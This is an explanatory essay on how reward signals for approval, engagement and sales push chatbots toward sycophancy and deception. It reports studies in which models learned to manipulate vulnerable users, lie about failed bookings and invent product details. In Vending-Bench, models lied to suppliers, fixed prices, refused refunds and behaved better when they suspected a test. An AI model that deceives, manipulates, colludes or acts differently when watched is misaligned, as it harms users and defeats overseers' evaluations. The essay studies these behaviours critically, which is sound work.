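Suppose a user asks a chatbot about her plan to put her savings into a café. One answer calls the plan brilliant, and another warns that the rent would take half of her likely sales. The chatbot's developer shows both answers to 100 raters, and 60 choose the flattering one.

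The company uses many comparisons like this to train a reward model, which reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from the 1950s, turns the scores of two answers into a predicted choice:

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 0.41 gives the higher-scoring answer a 60% chance, and a lead of 1 gives it 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. For the café question, the flattering answer ends up scoring about 0.41 higher.

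The 40 raters who preferred the warning narrow that gap, but a single score can't show that some people want candour. Users who share their preference get a chatbot trained on the same score as everyone else's.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective includes a penalty:

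expected score − β × expected log(new probability of the answer ÷ starting probability)

The starting probability is the chance that the chatbot would have given the same answer before this stage. The penalty grows as the chatbot moves away from its earlier behaviour, and β sets the penalty's weight. Engineers include the penalty because the reward model has learned from fairly ordinary answers. Without it, optimisation can produce strange text that the reward model scores too highly, much as an ad auction favours ads with inflated estimates.

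Suppose the chatbot has only these two answers to the café question and starts out flattering 10% of the time. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(score gap ÷ β), with these results:

| β | Chance of the flattering answer after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 86% |
| 0.05 | 99.7% |
| No penalty | 100% |

If training only weakly penalises a chatbot for departing from its original behaviour, a preference that 60% of raters share becomes something the chatbot acts on almost every time. A strong penalty limits this effect but also holds back good changes. For example, if a chatbot starts out flattering users 90% of the time and raters prefer candour, a strong penalty slows the improvement.

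### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. OpenAI combines several reward signals for such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

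Adding a new signal can change which answer scores higher, even if the old signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal gives the candid café answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. Once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher. At 40%, for example, it leads by 0.72 to 0.68.

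OpenAI has not published the actual reward weights. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. The company called its diagnosis an early assessment. The diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the same update minus the thumbs signal, so the share of the flattery that came from the buttons is unknown.

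Before the release, most of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B test's measures included thumbs ratings, so the test shared a weakness with the new reward.

None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they did not specifically report sycophancy and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

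By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. This reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its procedure. It said it would:

- treat problems of behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good
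- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- give more weight to testers who spend time talking to the model
- let some volunteers try certain models before release
- announce small updates, along with their known limitations

The first of these matters most, because it lets people use their judgement to overrule the numbers. In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That addresses only part of the problem, since a user can stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that agrees with everything she says.

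### Chai's reward for longer conversations

A company can also infer approval from what users do instead of paying contractors to rank tens of thousands of answers. Chai Research runs an app in which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on the app and argues that chatbots of this kind should optimise engagement and entertainment.

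The researchers trained a reward model on records of real conversations. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message after it, so only the last reply in each conversation counted as a failure. The chatbot produced four possible replies to each message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. The researchers didn't retrain the chatbot on this reward.

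In one A/B test, even this light use of a reward made conversations 51% longer than without the reward model, and Irvine and colleagues reported a largest gain of 70%. Choosing from 16 replies instead of four added about 14% but quadrupled the computation needed to generate them. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%.

The researchers then gave separate groups of new users different reward models for 30 days. One predicted whether the conversation would continue. Another predicted whether the user would accept a reply without pressing the button that asks for a new one. A third predicted whether both would happen. These are the changes compared with no reward model:

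| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains. If 100 of every 1,000 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the combined reward would have raised that to about 130.

Irvine and colleagues had assumed that captivating replies would both lengthen conversations and bring people back. All three rewards raised both measures, but a company that chose the reward that lengthened conversations most would have got the smallest gain in retention. The order of the top two for retention is less certain, because each retention figure could be off by about 4.5 percentage points either way.

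*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a starker pattern among users of Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot. Users in the top tenth for conversation length started fewer conversations. This is only a correlation and may reflect differences between users, whereas Chai assigned its reward models at random.

Chai also asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars. About 84% of the ratings were four stars, so they did little to distinguish excellent replies from adequate ones. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings changed conversation length by 1.2%, too little to rule out chance. One that predicted ratings of at least three stars raised it by 9.8%. The rare low ratings seem to have provided most of the useful information. OpenAI similarly says that a thumbs-down in ChatGPT usually means something went wrong.

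### Learning which users to manipulate

The GPT-4o update flattered users in general. A chatbot that can tell its users apart could manipulate only those who reward it for doing so, which would be harder to notice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. It talked to users played by other language models, which then gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A thumbs rating applies to one answer, not a pair, so the researchers used a training method that makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely without needing comparisons. They repeated the cycle of conversation and training until the approval rate stopped rising. There were four settings:

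| Setting | What the user wants | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | A ticket, though the booking tool fails | Say that the booking succeeded, or discourage the trip |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | An opinion on a disputed topic | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

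In most settings, the original model had almost always behaved well. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, showed the same change.

For these first results, the researchers assumed that every user would reward bad behaviour. That is reasonable for the booking task, because no user can see the failed booking, but most people in therapy would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use. So the researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. The chatbot received a short description of each user, with clues to whether they were gameable. Even when 2% of users were gameable, it learned to identify them and encourage their harmful urges, while giving the others suitable advice.

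Suppose, for example, that 80% of ordinary users and 30% of gameable users give a candid answer a thumbs-up, while 10% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable users give one to an encouraging answer.

| Policy | Average approval when 2% of users are gameable |
|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | 79.0% |
| Encouraging with everyone | 11.6% |
| Encouraging only with gameable users | 80.2% |

The third policy has the highest expected reward, so an optimiser that can tell the users apart will move towards it. Its expected reward is only 1.2 percentage points higher than that of candour, so a company comparing the two in an A/B test would see a small improvement in approval and have no obvious reason to investigate.

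Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were poor at detecting the behaviour even without the extra data. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original, presumably because the test questions lacked the clues that set off the behaviour.

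The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The judge was less likely to flag this, and users would find it harder to recognise as deception.

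Filtering also failed, less expectedly, in the therapy and politics settings. The judge could recognise and remove most of the harmful answers there, so the chatbot trained only on borderline cases that had passed, but it still learned to give plainly harmful answers.

The researchers also let one trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when it had to misread the user's situation to do so, so a search of its reasoning for stated bad intentions would have found few.

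These experiments used simulated users because testing on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. Williams and colleagues accept that their advice setting was unrealistic, because simulated users had a good experience after choosing the harmful action. The models are also small and from 2024. The study is good evidence that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but it can't establish how often commercial chatbots behave this way, which depends on how many real users reward harmful answers and on what else the company rewards.

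Paid raters should be harder to target than users, because a chatbot usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. A chatbot that remembers a user's past conversations has far more information about that user. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

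### Measuring flattery in real conversations

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the first lawsuit by a US state against OpenAI, cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, in which the chatbot said "yes" to users about ten times as often as "no". It also cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who studied the chat logs of Allan Brooks, a man ChatGPT had convinced he had made a great mathematical discovery. Adler found that the chatbot agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

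Adler's figures are strong evidence about one man's conversations, which Adler examined because they had gone badly wrong. The *Post*'s ratio covers many more people but is harder to interpret, because a perfectly honest chatbot would say "yes" ten times as often as "no" if users were right in ten out of every 11 cases. A better test would give a chatbot the same café plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts. Both sets of conversations also date from 2025 or earlier, so they do not measure how much 2026 models flatter people.

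### Do chatbot companies aim for engagement?

Williams and colleagues list commercial reasons for training on users' reactions. The data cost nothing, satisfied users may use the product more, and a company can tailor its chatbot to each person. Chai said it wanted engagement. OpenAI described a different aim for ChatGPT in August 2025, writing that it does not judge success by time spent or clicks and cares more about whether people finish what they came to do. It also said it looks at whether they come back each day, week or month.

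Chai's results suggest that this distinction is real, since length and return visits responded differently to the same rewards. But return visits are also a form of engagement, and people may come back to a chatbot because it flatters them.

Advertising gives a company another reason to want long conversations. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, it said that they would be clearly labelled, appear below answers and not influence the answers. It also said that advertisers would not see users' conversations, and that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Keeping ads separate from answers removes the incentive to recommend a product because its maker has paid, but the company still has an incentive to keep people talking, because someone who sends 20 messages gives it more chances to show an ad than someone who sends five. Whether that incentive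 affects the model depends on the reward signals and their weights, which outsiders cannot inspect.

In December 2025 a bipartisan group of US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). California Insider reported that they asked the companies to test for sycophancy before each release and to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety". OpenAI said it shared their concerns. A month later Kentucky sued Character.AI, whose app lets people design their own chatbots. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls this the first case by a state over harm from a chatbot.

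Florida's complaint, filed on 1 June 2026, makes the most direct claim about OpenAI's objective, alleging that the company designed ChatGPT to affirm users and suggest further topics to keep them talking. It argues that longer use brings OpenAI more training data, more paid subscriptions and a higher market value. It also says that ChatGPT told Brooks he would need a paid subscription to develop his theory, and that he bought one immediately.

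The complaint treats sycophancy as a deliberate feature, but a reward can produce flattery that nobody intended. OpenAI quickly withdrew the April 2025 update, which suggests that it did not intend at least the extreme sycophancy seen that week. The company's own account does support a narrower criticism, that it let users' approval outweigh its testers' doubts.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They argue that it engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks (summarised in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Their case is based on consumer protection law. They say it was unfair and deceptive to market ChatGPT as safe (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week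 of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states share the same lawyers and that long passages of the complaints are identical, so the complaints are not eight independent findings.

California and New York had been leading a wider investigation since June that covers user engagement and other topics (ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*). OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the states' concerns seriously (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026)). In November California sued as well, accusing the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)).

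OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that it has built protections for teenagers, reminds people to take breaks during long sessions and works with outside experts. According to OpenAI figures that Levy (2026) also reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and they spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it.

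That average is good evidence that most teenagers are not spending hours a day with ChatGPT. But it is weak evidence about the heaviest users, whom the states are most worried about. If 2% of teenage users spent five hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent nine minutes, the average would still be just under 15 minutes.

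## Language models set to sell

A shop with a sales chatbot can measure sales directly, so it doesn't need users' approval as a proxy. It can train the model with sales as the reward, or just instruct an existing model to "maximise profits". With instructions alone, the model's behaviour still depends on its earlier training, which may have rewarded something else.

### Training on customers' choices

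In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with short biographies, who each read both versions and chose the one they would buy, vote for or like. (One of the biographies was that of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.) El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices:

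- Rejection fine-tuning keeps the version that most people chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and trains the model to make that text more likely.
- Text feedback does the same, and also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 people said about the two versions.

The models were instructed to write a pitch that would encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description". But the customers saw only the pitches when they chose, so their choices could not reward accuracy. For one product, a sports watch case, neither the description nor the original model's pitch mentioned the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch described the case as having "high-quality materials", and after text feedback, it described the case as silicone.

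Training of this kind can make invented details more common even when nobody asked for them. Suppose 2.3% of a model's pitches contain an invented detail, and such a pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time. About 2.7% of the winning pitches will contain an invented detail. If the model learns to write like the winners and the company repeats the process, the share reaches 13% after ten rounds. El and Zou, however, made only one pass through their training data.

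### The rates behind the percentages

El and Zou report in their summary that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The sales and engagement gains measure how far above 50% the trained model scored when its text competed with the original model's, not growth in sales or likes. A 6.3% increase in sales therefore means that simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time.

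OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each text was deceptive. These are the results on 1,024 new products or news stories:

| Task and model | Training | Wins against the original | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
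| Sales, Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| News posts, Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| News posts, Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 6.3% and the 14.0% come from different versions of Llama. The version that sold best had a 5.7% rise in flagged pitches, and the one with the 14.0% rise sold slightly less.

That 14.0% amounts to about three extra pitches in 1,024. El and Zou ran the judge three times, and in two of those runs it flagged 26 pitches from each model, original and trained. The whole difference comes from the other run, in which it flagged 18 from the original and 28 from the trained one. This is too little to show that training made Llama more deceptive. Qwen's flagged pitches rose by 57% after rejection fine-tuning, but it sold hardly any more than before.

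The result for Qwen's news posts is much stronger. The judge flagged about 17 posts before training and 49 after, with little variation between runs. Llama's posts became more popular but were flagged less often, the only one of the ten combinations of model and test in which the harm fell. In the election task, the trained models won between 52% and 55% of votes, and both used more populist language and more numbers that did not appear in the candidate's biography.

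El and Zou repeated the work with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and deceptive pitches rose again, by averages of 19% and 18%. Invented numbers in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of dangerous behaviour fell by 6%. Across both audiences, flagged sales pitches rose in all eight comparisons. Some of the comparisons share baselines, so they are not all independent, but together they are better evidence than the 14.0% figure alone.

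### What the judge and the audience could miss

In the tests for disinformation, the judge looked for numbers that were not in the source. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. Such an error matters, but "disinformation" usually means a deliberate falsehood, and the test would also miss any false claim that contained no numbers. The sales test covered unfair or deceptive conduct under American consumer law, which is closer to what the label suggests.

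El and Zou checked the judge against human labels on 20 examples for each test. The judge matched the human labels on 18 of the 20 in four tests and on 16 in the test for dangerous encouragement. These results suggest that it handles obvious cases well, but the samples are too small to rule out rare errors. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of honest pitches, about ten of the roughly 23 pitches it flagged from the original Llama would be mistakes. A check that included ten honest pitches would have a 90% chance of finding no such mistakes.

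The simulated customers were a fair guide to what real people find persuasive. El and Zou showed 49 pairs of pitches to real people, who chose the trained Llama's pitch 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had chosen it 55.9% of the time. The evidence is a little weaker than 925 independent choices would be, because only 38 people made them. These people also never received the product. A real customer who found that her watch case wasn't silicone could return the watch, and a reward based on sales minus returns would then penalise the invented detail.

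Both models are also small by 2026 standards. A larger model might more reliably follow the instruction to be accurate, or it might invent details that are harder to catch.

The title implies more than the experiment tested. Moloch is an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, and Scott Alexander used the name in a 2014 essay about competition that leaves everyone worse off. But El and Zou trained each model on comparisons between its own texts. They did not simulate firms driving each other to lie or honest sellers going out of business. They also did not show that success requires deception, since Llama's news posts improved on both measures. They suggest testing for harmful behaviour during training and suppressing it, which might keep much of the gain in sales. Williams and colleagues got mixed results when they filtered harmful conversations out of a chatbot's training data.

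### Vending-Bench: a goal stated in the instructions

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives models a sales goal in words. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers go out of business or try to cheat it, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds. The simulation ends early if the model fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

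According to the instructions, each model will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance after one year. Andon Labs uses the balance to rank the models, not to train them.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results up to September 2026, including for Anthropic's Claude Opus models. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

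| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price agreements in all six contests with other models |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate deliveries, refused most refunds |
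| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected price agreements about 30 times |

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, broke truces and ignored refunds.

The balance excludes the cost of running the model, which is $810 a year for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these costs would cut Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381.

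Lying to a supplier can raise the balance directly. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price. The model then told a second supplier that the first charged $1.00, and the second matched that price, which would save $350 on 1,000 sodas. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, got a 40% discount by claiming to order more than 500 units a month exclusively from one supplier, while also buying from others (Claude World).

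A $3 refund takes $3 off the balance, so if refusing it doesn't reduce later sales, the model always scores better by refusing.

In the contests, which Andon Labs calls the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of one contest, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and its rivals all paid $1.50 per drink. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it charged $2.14. Customers in the Arena almost always buy the cheapest option. If 300 of them want a drink, three sellers who keep to the agreement make $65 each, while a seller who undercuts the others by a cent makes $192. GPT-5.6 Sol finished that contest in July 2026 with about $7,400, just ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000, according to TechFeed.

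More dishonest models did not consistently earn more. The most profitable model never lied. Claude Opus 4.8 did not deceive its suppliers and earned much less than its predecessor, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes failings that had little to do with honesty. The model sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and often left its machine mostly empty. Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price agreements in its five contests, yet it finished behind both rivals. A lie can still make money in a particular deal, as the soda example shows, but these models differ in too many other ways for their balances to measure how much lying is worth.

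### The wording of the goal and awareness of the simulation

The instructions make the final balance the only measure of success. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety testing, reports that in the contests, the Arena's prompt also threatens less profitable agents with shutdown. Pressure like this may well encourage misconduct, as small changes in wording raised prices in the experiments with GPT-4. But GPT-6 Astra had the same goal as the other models in the solo test and did not lie, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. A cleaner test would run one model through the same simulated year with and without an instruction to deal honestly.

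The models often suspect that they are in a simulation, and some use this as an excuse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the model's reasoning that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". In one contest, Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then later proposed it as "market stabilization". In a separate set of business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. But it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so, which suggests that it did not simply believe that nothing in a simulation counts.

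Suspicion can also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down price agreements as probably against the rules, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. A model that behaves well to avoid a penalty in the simulation may behave differently in a shop where it expects none.

Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, identified the task as a test and recalled from a paper that each product had a set sensitivity to price. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customer complaints as a possible exam question. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came 12th, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model was partly right, because Andon Labs does build failing suppliers and refund demands into the test.

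A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured this effect on a different kind of task. When a line was added to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single test environment, but it suggests that good conduct in a recognisable test is becoming weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere. Andon Labs now also copies its real businesses into simulations to make tests that are realistic and repeatable (ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*).

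### Project Vend: a shopkeeper that gave too much away

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. They nicknamed the shopkeeper Claudius. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions, which included the line "Your task is to generate profits" and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

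Claudius lost money, mostly by charging too little. Anthropic staff talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also gave staff 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When an employee questioned this, Claudius said it would end the discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

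Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, the training conflicted with Claude's instructions, which were to make a profit over months. Claude made each decision in a conversation with someone who wanted a lower price, and in most of the conversations a chatbot learns from, the right response is to give the person what they ask for. Training on approval can produce flattery in much the same way.

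Anthropic did not test this explanation by putting a model with different training in the same shop. Claudius also had trouble keeping track of information, and its customers enjoyed trying to trick it. Some of its losses probably came from ordinary mistakes.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) gives some idea of what helped in the second phase. The company switched to newer Claude models, showed Claudius what it had paid for each item, and let it collect payment before ordering. It also made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which was among the most effective changes. Weeks with losses largely disappeared.

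Anthropic also had a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, manage Claudius. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up all the revenue from a sale, while discounts gave up only part of it. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so Cash was also too lenient with customers.

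A rule such as "check the cost before you quote a price" worked better than pressure to make money, probably because it left less to the model's judgement. Claudius could follow the rule by looking up the cost, but pursuing profit meant weighing a customer's satisfaction against a few dollars, and earlier training has the most influence on judgements of that kind.

El and Zou's experiment had the opposite arrangement. Their instructions asked for accuracy while training rewarded sales, and the models' pitches became slightly less accurate. In both cases behaviour moved towards what training had rewarded, so a company can't tell from a model's prompt alone how it will balance two aims. Anthropic has suggested that reinforcement learning could reward sound business decisions and discourage sales at a loss. That might make the models less generous, but a reward that counted only profit would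 also favour the false quotes and refused refunds seen in Vending-Bench.

Claudius dealt with real colleagues who could keep arguing, while the models in Vending-Bench deal with simulated customers and suppliers, so comparing the two doesn't show that Claude models simply went from generous to greedy between 2025 and 2026. AI companies also don't publish enough about their training to show which rewards might have changed.

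### Shops and businesses up to late 2026

By August 2025 seven real machines were running in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in sales, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Anthropic also let *Wall Street Journal* journalists test Claudius in their newsroom. The journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). They were trying to break the system, so the episode is weak evidence about ordinary customers, but some people will try the same thing in a public shop.

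Later businesses have lost money for other reasons. Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna. When a reporter visited in September 2026, the shop had no customers, nothing useful to buy and mounting losses (Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026)). In August, Luna had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote and needed a reminder, so excessive kindness was probably not the reason for the delay. In Stockholm, Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running a café before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model.

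In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs asks models to think up their own businesses and make as much real profit as they can. All the businesses on the benchmark's page in late 2026 were losing money. One that prints funeral programmes the day they are ordered had made two sales and lost $503, and a Christmas business called Santa Picked Up had made four sales and lost $177.

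## What follows when a reward leaves something out

Most deployed rewards omit something that people care about, such as returned coats or whether a comment was kind. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such an omission is bound to do harm. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the optimiser's reward covers only some of them. Because resources are limited, the optimiser can eventually raise one attribute only by lowering another.

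### A ten-hour budget

Suppose a newsletter has ten hours of work to spend on each issue, split between appeal (headlines, pictures and jokes) and accuracy. The true value of an issue to its readers is

value = ln(1 + appeal) + ln(1 + accuracy)

where both are in hours and ln is the natural logarithm, which makes each extra hour on either task add less than the one before. The publisher's software chooses the split, and its reward counts only appeal.

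| Hours on appeal (the reward) | Hours on accuracy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 3.30 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.47 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.58 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.30 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.40 |

If the newsletter starts with two hours on appeal, moving three hours from accuracy to appeal makes it better. A publisher who checked the results then would see reward and value rising together, and could easily conclude that the reward was right. Moving another three hours cancels the gain, and the last hour alone lowers the value by 0.60.

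Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser converges, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were above that level, the optimiser could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes, and get a higher reward. The proof assumes that every attribute uses up resources and that the reward rises with each attribute it includes.

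Neglect of this kind is sometimes harmless. If an hour of appeal were always worth the same as an hour of accuracy, every split would be equally good. A second theorem covers the harmful cases. Roughly, it requires that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad, which diminishing returns can ensure. If this holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the optimiser will eventually push the true value below any given level.

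In the newsletter, accuracy can't fall below zero hours, so the value never drops below 2.40. But if made-up stories could lower accuracy to −0.99 and free up the equivalent of another 0.99 hours for appeal, the value would fall to −2.12.

Both theorems describe the end result of optimisation, and the second assumes that the optimiser gets as close as it can to the highest possible reward. Companies often change the reward long before that, so the theorems are a better guide to the direction of the damage than to its size.

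### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart made a related observation about monetary policy in 1975. He noticed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen:

- Choosing the highest score favours lucky errors, as in the optimiser's curse.
- A pattern that holds in ordinary cases can fail in extreme ones. More appeal improves the newsletter at two hours and harms it at nine.
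- The measure may not cause the thing it predicts, as may be true of saved pins and return visits at Pinterest.
- People can game the measure, as Facebook users did with comments containing only a full stop.

### Can a simpler reward be safe?

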